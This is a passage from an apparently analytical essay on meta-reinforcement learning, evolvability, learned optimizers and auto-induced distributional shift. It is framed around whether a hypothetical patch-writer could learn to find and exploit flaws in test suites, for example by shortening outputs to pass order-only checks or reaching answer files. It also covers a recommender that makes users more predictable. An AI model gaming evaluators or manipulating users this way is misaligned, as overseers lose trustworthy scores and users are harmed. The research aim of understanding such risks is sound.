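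Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, all simple enough to calculate the optimal behaviour. They trained ten networks on each task, and the trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour.

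The researchers also examined how the networks reached their answers. An optimal slot-machine player only needs to remember how often each machine has won and lost. The researchers fitted a mapping from this kind of record to a network's memory, and found that the network's outputs from the mapped state closely matched the optimal player's. The match between memory states is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) supports a similar view with several illustrative experiments, in which the network's activity works like a belief about which task it faces.

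According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the theory holds only if the network can represent the optimal strategy and training can find it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives much the same conditions for networks that predict sequences and cites evidence that transformers can meet them.

With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network that Duan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning averaged 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

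Ortega and colleagues also assume that the true task is one of those in the training distribution. If a patch-writer trained only on types A and B met a third type, it would still divide its belief between A and B. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the related point that such agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty.

### Language models that learn between attempts

DeepMind scaled the method up with its adaptive agent, AdA, which trained in a large space of simulated tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of its training. Both improved with repeated trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans.

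Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, with a system called LaMer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in trials of up to three attempts. Each attempt starts from the same position, and the trial ends at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context, and it adapts by reading them.

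An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ receives the credit

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the reward from the rest of the current attempt. The sum adds the rewards from later attempts, numbered from 0 to $N-1$, and multiplies them by the cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ once for each attempt further ahead. At the default of 0.6, reward from the next attempt counts for 60%, and reward from the one after that for 36%. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ at 0, a failed first attempt would get no credit for revealing something that helped later attempts.

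The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by GiGPO, the strongest of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Webshop is a simulated online shop.

| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
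| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures. The researchers gave both methods the same number of training attempts, though LaMer's training took about twice as long.

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt, as expected if it trades some early success for information. The trade is worthwhile under its training objective. If a MineSweeper success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer averages 0.60 and GiGPO 0.54.

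But trying different things also raises success over three attempts, as it does for a patch-writer with a fixed list of tricks. If every MineSweeper board gave LaMer an independent 44.1% chance on each attempt, it would solve 83% of the boards within three, more than the 74.4% it actually solved. Some boards are harder than others, so plain retrying would do worse than 83%, but we can't tell how much worse. GiGPO gained little from retrying because its behaviour had become much less varied. Someone could wipe the trained model's memory between attempts and measure how much of the gain disappears, to separate inference from variety.

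Sokoban also differs from the other two because the whole board is visible. The model has no hidden facts to discover, so it can improve only by trying other plans or correcting bad ones.

The reflections seem to matter. Jiang and colleagues trained a version that kept only the record of past moves, and it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, fewer than GiGPO. A version that kept only the reflections solved 56.4%, and on MineSweeper it reached 80.5%, better than keeping both.

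LaMer kept its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning on harder versions of the games. It was ahead by 10 points with the most boxes in Sokoban and by 5 with the most mines in MineSweeper. The researchers also trained it on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. The cooling tasks were only modestly new, because the training chores included heating and cleaning objects. LaMer's lead was about as large on the familiar cleaning tasks (22 points) as on cooling (23 points).

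### Opponents and their weaknesses

Finding the weak point of an unfamiliar opponent is closer to what a patch-writer would have to do. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three-game series, each against a single opponent, without telling the model which opponent it faced. Some opponents moved at random, some favoured certain patterns, and some chose their moves by simulating how the game might continue.

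MAGE rewards improvement from one game to the next. If $R(\tau_n)$ is the result of game $n$ and $R(\tau_0) = 0$, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})\right] = R(\tau_N)$$

Only the last game's result counts, so the agent can use the earlier games for probing with little loss of reward. In practice, the researchers also discount later games, so the first result keeps some weight.

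At Tic-Tac-Toe, MAGE succeeded at least once in 67.2% of its series against MCTS-100, a program that picks moves by simulation, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. Because one success per series is enough, the doubt about plain retrying applies here too. At Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, MAGE and GiGPO both reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6%. A model with only a suitable prompt reached 64.8%, so the game leaves almost no room to show adaptation.

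Yang and colleagues then tested MAGE on opponents it had not met in training. Against MCTS-1000, a stronger version of the simulating program, its draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over the series. Against a nearly optimal poker program, it reached the ceiling of 50.8%. They interpret this as generalisation, but these opponents have hardly any weaknesses to find, so the results are better evidence of sound defence than of exploitation. A more relevant test would use an opponent with an obvious flaw that none of the training opponents shared.

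Even that test would not support the claim about flaws, since a game is supposed to reward beating a weak player. The slot machines, mazes, household chores and shopping tasks also rewarded what the researchers wanted done. In the notation for proxies, $\hat{R}$ and $R$ were the same, so these experiments support the claim about run-time inference but not the one about flaws.

### Rewards the network has never seen

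A new evaluator may also reward something that no training evaluator rewarded. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined this case by varying environments and rewards separately. They trained a simulated two-legged walker on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with the same reward for walking forwards. The trained walker adapted well to new bodies, but when the researchers rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, it failed to follow the new reward.

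Variety in the world therefore didn't make up for a lack of varied rewards. Training a patch-writer on ten thousand different broken programs with a single test suite would probably teach it little about reading an unfamiliar suite. If the diversity thresholds for learning new tasks carry over here, they would apply to the number of distinct evaluators.

Grigsby and colleagues propose a hybrid called MetaBFM, which also practises many objectives of its own without any reward labels. When it meets a new reward, it can fit a simple formula to the rewards it has observed:

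$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2$$

Here $\phi(s_i)$ is a list of learned features of situation $s_i$, $r_i$ is the reward observed there, and $z$ gives each feature's weight in the reward formula. MetaBFM then acts to maximise the reward that the fitted formula predicts. The fitted formula is an explicit model of the evaluator, but the researchers built in the fitting step instead of having the outer loop learn it.

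With this method the walker learned to follow the new rewards, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per trial it had trained on. On MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MetaBFM failed on all five held-out kinds of manipulation. It did adapt when the researchers rewarded the arm for reaching hidden positions like those it had visited while exploring. This suggests that working out a new reward helps only if the system can already do something close to what the reward requires. A patch-writer could work out that a test suite checks only order and length, but still fail to exploit it if it had never learned to write a list of the right length.

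## Can evolution select for the ability to search?

In meta-reinforcement learning, designers give a network several attempts at each task and credit its early actions with later rewards. Biological evolution has no designer to arrange this. An organism survives or dies according to its traits in the present environment, and when the environment changes, its descendants need new traits, which arise by mutation. Lineages differ in their *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation, and biologists have long debated whether selection can improve it.

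### Selecting a lineage for its variation

Suppose each patch-writer now gets a single attempt at a suite and, if it passes, leaves mutated copies of itself to face the next one. Two patch-writers both return the empty list. In the first, a single setting controls whether the list is empty or as long as the input. The second produces its empty list in a dozen steps, which would all have to change to give a list of that length. The two score the same until a suite checks the number of items. Then a copy of the first needs only one mutation to return a list of the right length, filled with copies of one number. Almost all copies of the second will fail.

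The difference compounds with each change of suite. Suppose each patch-writer leaves 100 copies and its line continues if at least one of them passes. If each copy passes with probability 0.01, the line survives one change 63% of the time and three in a row about 25% of the time. With a probability of 0.001, those figures fall to 9.5% and about 0.09%.

*Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans, 2021) demonstrates the effect with genomes that consist of two numbers. The first is the genome's fitness, and the second sets how far its offspring's fitness can stray from its own but has no effect on its own survival. When many genomes survived each generation, the second number rose steadily and fitness improved faster and faster. When only the best genome survived, the second number showed no trend, because a genome with slightly lower fitness but a higher second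 number disappeared before its descendants could benefit. An engineer who keeps only the top-scoring program in each round would similarly give evolvability little chance to spread.

This kind of selection is weak. *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection* (Wagner, 2022) calls it "second order" because a mutation that changes only evolvability matters only through its future effects. It also looks paradoxical. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) points out that selection can't favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced, and that favouring it for past benefits isn't the same as preparing for the future.

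A higher mutation rate avoids part of the paradox, because more variation may help in almost any new environment. But it carries no information about which variations are worth trying. The type of mutation also matters. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment that changed which types of mutation the bacterium *E. coli* tends to make. Strains biased towards normally rare types had access to a broader set of beneficial mutations, while strains with a stronger version of the usual bias quickly used up theirs.

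### What past environments can teach a lineage

Kounios and colleagues resolve the paradox by comparing evolution to machine learning. A learning system can handle cases it has never seen if they share some structure with its training examples, and nobody thinks this requires foresight. A lineage could likewise record the structure its past environments had in common, and the record would be useful in any later environment with that structure.

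The genome needs a way to store the record. If each gene controls one trait, a genome can hold only its current set of traits, and adapting to a new environment overwrites the old set. In a gene-regulation network, genes turn each other up or down, so one mutation can change several traits together. The connections between genes can then store which traits occur together in successful organisms. Kounios and colleagues simulated evolution on a landscape with many local peaks, where a population easily gets stuck. With one gene per trait, evolution never found the best combination in 1,000 attempts. With a highly evolved network, it found the best combination from all 1,000 starting points. Kounios and colleagues also note that someone could construct a landscape whose peaks have nothing in common, where a record of past peaks would be useless.

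If evolution resembles learning, it should also over-fit, recording the accidents of past environments along with their shared structure. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tested this with simulated insects. Each insect had four body features, such as front wings, each with two working forms, which gave 16 possible targets. The researchers selected for three targets in rotation, then checked which insects the evolved network tended to produce without further selection.

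The result depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every 2 generations, the network produced a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed about every 40,000 generations, the network learned to produce all three targets and three untargeted members of the class. But it produced the untargeted members only rarely, and no rotation speed led to a network that produced the whole class.

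At first, the networks became better at producing both the past targets and the unseen ones. Then they kept improving on the past targets but got worse on the unseen ones. Adding noise to the targets only delayed this decline. A penalty on strong connections stopped it, and a penalty on the number of connections led to a network that produced all 16 insects. When that penalty was too high, the network learned nothing.

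This is the evolutionary version of the memorisation that Yin and colleagues found in meta-learning, and the remedy is similar. It also shows that a lineage can prepare for new combinations of familiar features, since every new insect was such a combination. A lineage of patch-writers might evolve separate settings for faking the order, the length and the running time of a program. It could adapt quickly to a suite with an unfamiliar combination of oversights, but we would have no reason to expect the settings to help with a judge that marks essays.

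### Bacteria that evolved a switch

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a three-year experiment that selected bacteria for their ability to evolve. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can take two forms in a still glass vessel. CEL+ makes large amounts of cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface, while CEL− makes none and colonises the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other, because the mat gives CEL− mutants a place to grow, and CEL− cells use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mutants that can live at the surface.

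The procedure forced each lineage to switch back and forth:

1. Start a vessel with a single CEL+ type and leave it for six days.
2. Spread a sample on a plate and look for CEL− colonies.
3. Use one CEL− colony to start a fresh vessel and leave it for three days.
4. Look for CEL+ colonies, use one to start the next vessel, and repeat.

Because every vessel began with one colony, the lineage had to produce the other form by mutation each time. A lineage that failed went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The researchers ran four separate populations, A to D, of eight lineages each.

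Population D died out after all its lineages failed. In populations A and C, the winning lineages had lost a gene for repairing DNA, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome by about 300 and 350 times. In population B, the overall mutation rate did not change, but switching mutations gradually became concentrated in a single gene, which eventually accounted for 306 of 520 switches between forms. Of these, 186 came from adding or removing copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence.

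The sequence works as a switch because cells read a gene three letters at a time. One extra copy adds seven letters, which shifts the grouping of all the letters after it, so the cell can no longer make the working protein. A signalling molecule then builds up and the cell starts making cellulose. When the cell's copying machinery slips and removes the extra copy, the protein works again and cellulose production stops. Such slips are more common where a sequence already repeats, so each extra copy makes further changes more likely.

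Lineages with the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive their next switch as lineages that had changed form in other ways. As the switch spread, extinctions in population B fell from 26% to 10% per round. With five extra copies, the mutation rate at this spot was more than 10,000 times the original rate.

The gene's history shows how selection overcame the paradox. Before the switch took over, 24 mutations had accumulated in or near the gene, each causing a change of form that the bacteria needed at the time. Some mutations damaged the protein, and others compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as at the start. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to mutation, and the rate of slips had tripled before the winning lineage had an extra copy. Each step was beneficial when it happened, and lineages that had by chance taken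 steps with better long-term effects then replaced those that had not.

In a harsher test, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a type with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every 24 hours. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing its extra copy went extinct at the next one. Lineages that instead gained copies survived, and after ten switches they had eight extra copies on average.

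The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), which announced the result, describes it as adaptation "with foresight", although Paul Rainey, the senior author, refers only to what "appears to be" foresight. The bacteria had a record of two recurring states, and the follow-up test changed how often they had to switch but not what they had to switch to. But the switch had one broader benefit. Among changes from CEL+ to CEL−, 21% of those made with the switch came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of the others, and some of these mutations improved growth. The researchers think switching early leaves a lineage more time to adapt in other ways.

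Barnett and colleagues call their procedure "contrived", and they suspect that such strict selection on lineages is limited in nature. If they had not replaced extinct lineages, all four populations would have died out early. The switch evolved in only one of the four populations, even though all four went through the same procedure.

### Which kinds of change raise evolvability?

With digital organisms, researchers can vary the pattern of environmental change and repeat each experiment many times. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues did this in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), using Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Programs run faster if they perform certain logical tasks. The researchers alternated between two environments, each penalising the tasks the other rewarded, and ran 20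 populations under each pattern of change for about 30,000 generations.

They then took the most common program from each population and made every possible version of it with one or two mutations, which gave more than three million mutants per program. They counted the mutants that were perfectly suited to the other environment:

| Pattern of change | Typical number of mutants suited to the other environment |
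|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| Switch about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switch about every 30 generations | 45,803 |
| Random set of tasks about every 30 generations | 16 |

Changing the environment at an intermediate speed had the largest effect, but only when the same environments came back. Random changes at the same speed had almost no effect on the mutants.

Kumawat and colleagues gave the evolved programs 127 new tasks. Programs that had evolved under different patterns of change did about equally well, so the thousands of useful mutants did not help. The result was different in a second set of experiments, where the mutation rate could also evolve. Populations that faced switches every 30 generations, whether regular or random, had kept high mutation rates. Descendants of the regularly switched programs learned about 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the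 original ancestor. The same differences appeared when the researchers transplanted the evolved mutation rates into programs from the first set.

This result is discouraging for the idea that learned search would work on an unseen evaluator. The lineages had stored detailed information about familiar environments, but in a new one they benefited simply from making more random changes. This doesn't contradict Kouvaris and colleagues, because their new targets were built from the same parts as the old ones.

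We also can't predict the outcome from the pattern of change alone. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) argue that most earlier research had studied a single pair of environments. They simulated organisms that had to develop a target pattern across a row of cells, with the target alternating between two versions, and tested 105 such pairs. They closely analyzed 15 pairs, all with the same timing. Two pairs produced lineages that became faster at switching by mutation, and two others produced organisms that could develop either pattern without mutation. In many of the rest, evolvability didn't improve by the researchers' measures.

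Adapting to one environment could even make adapting to the other harder. In one pair, the population ended each period at a point where almost no mutation changed its fitness in the next environment, so selection had little to act on. Whether a lineage of patch-writers became more evolvable would similarly depend on whether its exploits for different suites were a few mutations apart, and nobody could tell that from a description of the suites.

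### Search through copies that fail

Even a very evolvable lineage doesn't search in-context. A *Pseudomonas* cell with the switch doesn't try one form, notice that it is doing badly and change to the other. Instead, some of its descendants happen to take a different form. Most of its descendants are in the wrong form for the next vessel, and the few in the right form produce the next generation. The lineage carries information forward only in the survivors' DNA. Ofria's digital organisms adapted to his revised tests in the same way.

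Some disease-causing bacteria use this kind of search against the immune system. Barnett and colleagues compare their switch to the *contingency loci* of these bacteria, which are mutation-prone repeats in genes that affect how a cell interacts with its surroundings. Some of these genes encode surface proteins that the immune system learns to recognise. The immune system kills cells whose protein it recognises, but cells that have already switched to another version survive and multiply until it recognises that version too.

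The immune system is in effect an evaluator that keeps changing its criteria, and the bacteria evade it without representing those criteria. Several genetic switches together can produce many variants. Ten genes that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and if each gene flips in one new cell out of a thousand, about 10,000 of every million new cells will differ from their parents. Barnett and colleagues suggest that such combinations could also help in situations the lineage has never encountered.

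A large population can find a loophole even if no individual searches for it. In the K-loophole model with ten loopholes, a single system makes 4.5 wrong guesses on average before it finds the right one. If a hundred copies each make one random guess, the chance that all of them miss is about 1 in 38,000. When copies take few resources to make and a lineage needs only one survivor, there is little selection pressure for individuals that probe. The pressure is stronger when copies take many resources to make, or when each individual has to face the same evaluator many times.

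An engineer who watches only the best score in a population of patch-writers could easily mistake evolution for probing. In both cases, the score would drop when the test suite changes and then recover. To tell them apart, the engineer could stop all mutation, give one copy ten attempts at the new suite and see whether it improves.

### Moving the search into one lifetime

Kumawat and colleagues note that their programs couldn't sense their environment, and that organisms that can sense it might adjust within a lifetime instead of relying on mutation. Such adjustment is the plasticity discussed earlier, and learning is one form of it. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed that learning can also make evolution much faster, even though parents don't pass on what they learned.

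Suppose an organism benefits only if twenty yes-or-no settings are all correct. Without learning, an organism with nineteen correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't build up the solution gradually. Now suppose the organism inherits some correct settings and can try 1,000 random combinations of the others during its life. It finds the solution 39% of the time with nine correct settings, 62% with ten, and 86% with eleven. Each additional correct setting now improves its chances. As Houghton (2024) says in *Cooperation as well as learning*, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

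Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. If the solution never changes, the effect can eventually make learning unnecessary, because an organism that inherits all twenty settings spends no time on trials. A patch-writer that always met the same flaw could evolve from searching for the exploit to having it built in. The search lasts only if the flaw keeps changing, which the conditions for probing already require.

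Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, connects the Baldwin effect to meta-learning more directly. In his model, each failure during childhood carries a risk of death, so the chance of reaching adulthood is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log F = \sum_n L(\theta_n)$$

Here $F$ is the chance of surviving childhood, $\theta_n$ describes the learner after $n$ steps, and $L$ is the logarithm of its chance of surviving the next step. As in meta-reinforcement learning, an early loss can be worthwhile if it leads to later gains. An organism that never explores and survives each of ten steps with probability 0.9 reaches adulthood 35% of the time. One that explores for two steps, surviving each with probability 0.8, and then survives each of the other eight with probability 0.98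 reaches adulthood 54% of the time. But if learning the same thing took a single step with a survival chance of only 0.4, its chance of reaching adulthood would drop to 33%, and selection would favour the organism that never explores.

Simulations by Petak and colleagues show that evolution can produce plasticity where it might have produced a mutational switch. Some of the simulated organisms could develop either pattern, using the starting state of their cells as a cue for which one to develop. Some of these also developed the correct pattern from starting states that their lineage had never encountered, which Petak and colleagues interpret as a sign that evolution had found something close to the general rule behind the targets. However, the cue indicated which target applied before the organisms did anything, so they had no need to test for it.

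Evolution can also shape the rules by which a network changes itself. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave each simulated robot a neural network with random connection strengths, which then changed at every moment of its life according to

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\,o_i o_j + B\,o_i + C\,o_j + D)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $o_i$ and $o_j$ are their current activity. The other five numbers define the connection's learning rule. Evolution tuned these five numbers separately for each of 12,288 connections, but did not tune the strengths.

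Najarro and Risi evolved rules that change a network's connections as it controls a four-legged robot. They selected the rules on an undamaged robot and one with a damaged right front leg. Starting with a random network, a robot with these rules learned to walk within 100 time steps. The rules also worked on a robot with a damaged left front leg, where a network with fixed connections failed. In a car-racing game, networks with evolved rules averaged 872 points on new tracks, compared with 711 for fixed networks.

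So an outer loop of blind mutation and selection can produce adaptation within a single lifetime, even to a body the lineage has never had. But the robot received no reward or error signal while it lived. It adapted only to what it sensed of its body and surroundings, so it could not have detected a new reward for walking backwards. To search for an evaluator's flaws, the network would need a learning rule that also takes the score as an input.

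## Do learned optimizers exploit whatever scores them?

The robots that Najarro and Risi evolved adapted without ever receiving a score. A *learned optimizer* improves something step by step, using an update rule that came from training or evolution instead of a human designer. The kind most like a patch-writer is a *black-box* optimizer, which can only submit candidates to its scorer and receive their scores.

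### From past scores to the next query

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, trained recurrent networks to do this. Each candidate, or query, is a short list of numbers, such as the settings of a machine-learning program. At every step the network computes

$$h_t, x_t = \text{RNN}_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the last query, $y_{t-1}$ is its score, $h$ is the network's memory, and $x_t$ is the next query. The memory works as it does in meta-reinforcement learning.

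The researchers trained the networks on randomly generated smooth functions, in runs that grew from 10 to 100 queries. Training used the slopes of these functions, but a finished network needs only the scores. In one version, a network earned credit at each query for the amount by which it beat its previous best. If higher scores are better (the researchers minimised a loss, so the signs here are reversed), the credits add up to

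$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max\left(f(x_t) - \max_{i<t} f(x_i),\; 0\right) = \max_{t \le T} f(x_t) - f(x_1)$$

A low-scoring query therefore only uses up a turn, which is one of the conditions that favour probing. Networks trained this way kept exploring until late in the run, while those trained on the total of all their scores explored less and often missed the best point.

The trained networks also worked on standard test functions, steering simulated particles and tuning machine-learning programs. In runs of up to 100 queries, they roughly matched expert-engineered software, and they ran about 10,000 times faster than one of these packages. But it was difficult to train networks for longer runs, and each network could handle only a fixed number of inputs.

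Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, removed the restriction on inputs. An evolution strategy draws a population of candidates $x_j$ around a mean $m$, scores them and moves the mean:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,m_t + \alpha \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Designers usually fix the weights $w_j$ in advance, for example by giving equal weight to the top half of candidates. Lange and colleagues used a small network to set them from each candidate's standardised score, its rank and whether it beat the best earlier score. The whole rule has fewer than 500 parameters. An outer evolution strategy tuned them on mathematical functions with at most ten inputs.

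The learned rule could then train neural networks with thousands of weights to classify images and control simulated robots. With the fewest attempts allowed, it beat hand-designed strategies on five of seven tasks. The researchers found that a short formula based on rank gave nearly the same weights, and a strategy using that formula did about as well on the robot tasks. So the outer loop had mostly found a better way to favour high scorers, which doesn't require knowing what the scores measure.

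### How far learned rules transfer

Researchers have also tried to automate the design of update rules for reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether an automatic process could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) described a discovered rule under which agents learn to predict upcoming large rewards, among other things.

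*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, reports that the rule, Disco57, beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games, with an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86. It also worked on three benchmarks that weren't used to discover it: ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. A version discovered on more varied environments was stronger. Agents using either version adapt by changing their weights over a long training run rather than in context.

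Other learned optimizers train neural networks using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the score. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) found that such optimizers generalised to new tasks "with similar structure". Generalising further proved difficult. An optimizer called VeLO took 4,000 months of computing on a specialised chip to train but failed on models with more than 600 million parameters, according to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026).

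Training the paper's own optimizer took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor and used four tasks with tiny images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its own training. It sets only the direction of each update, and the user chooses the step size. An earlier version that also learned a schedule of step sizes failed on large models.

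Learned optimizers are still weak on long runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, explain that every error affects all later steps, and that an optimizer whose practice runs always start from the beginning mostly practises the early steps. They restarted many practice runs from saved later points. The resulting optimizer beat Muon, a strong hand-designed method, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still ahead at 1.3 billion.

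The part of Lange and colleagues' rule that adjusts the step size could also fail on long runs. In both cases, the parts that depend on the problem's length or scale transferred badly, while the general rule of moving towards whatever scored well transferred much further.

### Why a flaw looks like a success

Suppose two test suites give identical scores to every possible patch, but the designers of one want a sorted copy of the input, while the designers of the other want any sorted list, even an empty one. Returning an empty list exploits the first suite but is a correct answer to the second. A black-box optimizer receives the same scores from both suites, so it submits the same patches. It can't respond to the difference between the score $\hat{R}$ and what the designers want, $R$, without some input other than the score. Gradients don't help, because they are slopes of $\hat{R}$.

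Selecting optimizers that raise scores faster therefore also selects for faster exploitation wherever flaws offer the easiest gains. Suppose an optimizer can choose how many items a broken sorting program returns, and the program leaves them in random order. If the suite checks only the order, a list of $k$ different items passes with probability $1/k!$:

| Items returned | Tests passed |
|---|---|
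| 5 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 100% |

The score rises each time the list gets shorter, so an optimizer that follows rising scores will end up with a program that returns a single item. A correct sort would also pass every test, but a half-finished repair may score no better than the broken program. A faster optimizer reaches the one-item list sooner.

If honest improvements gave the steadiest gains, the same optimizer would reach an honest solution sooner. Whether it finds a flaw also depends on the flaw's shape. Chen and colleagues trained their networks on smooth functions, and a search suited to those could easily miss a flaw that raises the score only at one isolated setting, because no slope leads to it. Neither they nor Lange and colleagues tested their optimizers on deliberately flawed scorers, so we can't tell from their results how often exploiting a flaw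 would be the easiest way to raise the score.

An optimizer's exploits are also limited by its *query space*, the set of candidates it can submit. If it controls three settings of a sorting program and none of them affects the output's length, it can't shorten the list. When Chen and colleagues' networks tuned machine-learning programs, they could have found settings that happened to suit the test data but could not have edited the data. Lange and colleagues' rule had much more freedom on the robot tasks, because each query was a full set of network weights and could produce any behaviour the network was capable of. A patch-writer that submits arbitrary code may be able to reach the answer files, as GenProg did.

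### Adding an outer loop

A learner's actions can also affect the conditions under which an evaluator scores it later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies whether learners take advantage of this. It calls an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner doesn't adopt it, and tests whether an outer loop can *reveal* such incentives.

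In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the next step's reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers wanted a learner that maximised only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. They set its learning algorithm to ignore later rewards, and on its own it almost always defected.

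They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. Every $T$ steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the most recent step, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations and small $T$, the learners often cooperated, although the rewards and the inner learning algorithm had not changed.

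A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 0.5 once. If it keeps defecting, it gets −0.5 at every step after that, while steady cooperators get 0 and so rank higher. Even an interval of one step can favour cooperators, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two likely causes separately. With an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one step. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and later rewards ignored. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, because its current action was correlated with its previous one. This happened only when they gave it a particular starting memory, but it shows that an outer loop isn't the only way to reveal the incentive.

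Another test involved predicting two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error, but it removes the randomness from the other number in the next round. This can lower the total error if the other number's variance is normally above 0.25. Ordinary training did not produce this strategy, but it often appeared in large populations trained with the outer loop.

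The researchers proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its sacrifice. This reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender had to predict clicks, and it could become more accurate by predicting better or by making users more predictable. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without the outer loop. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed sooner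 and to a greater extent.

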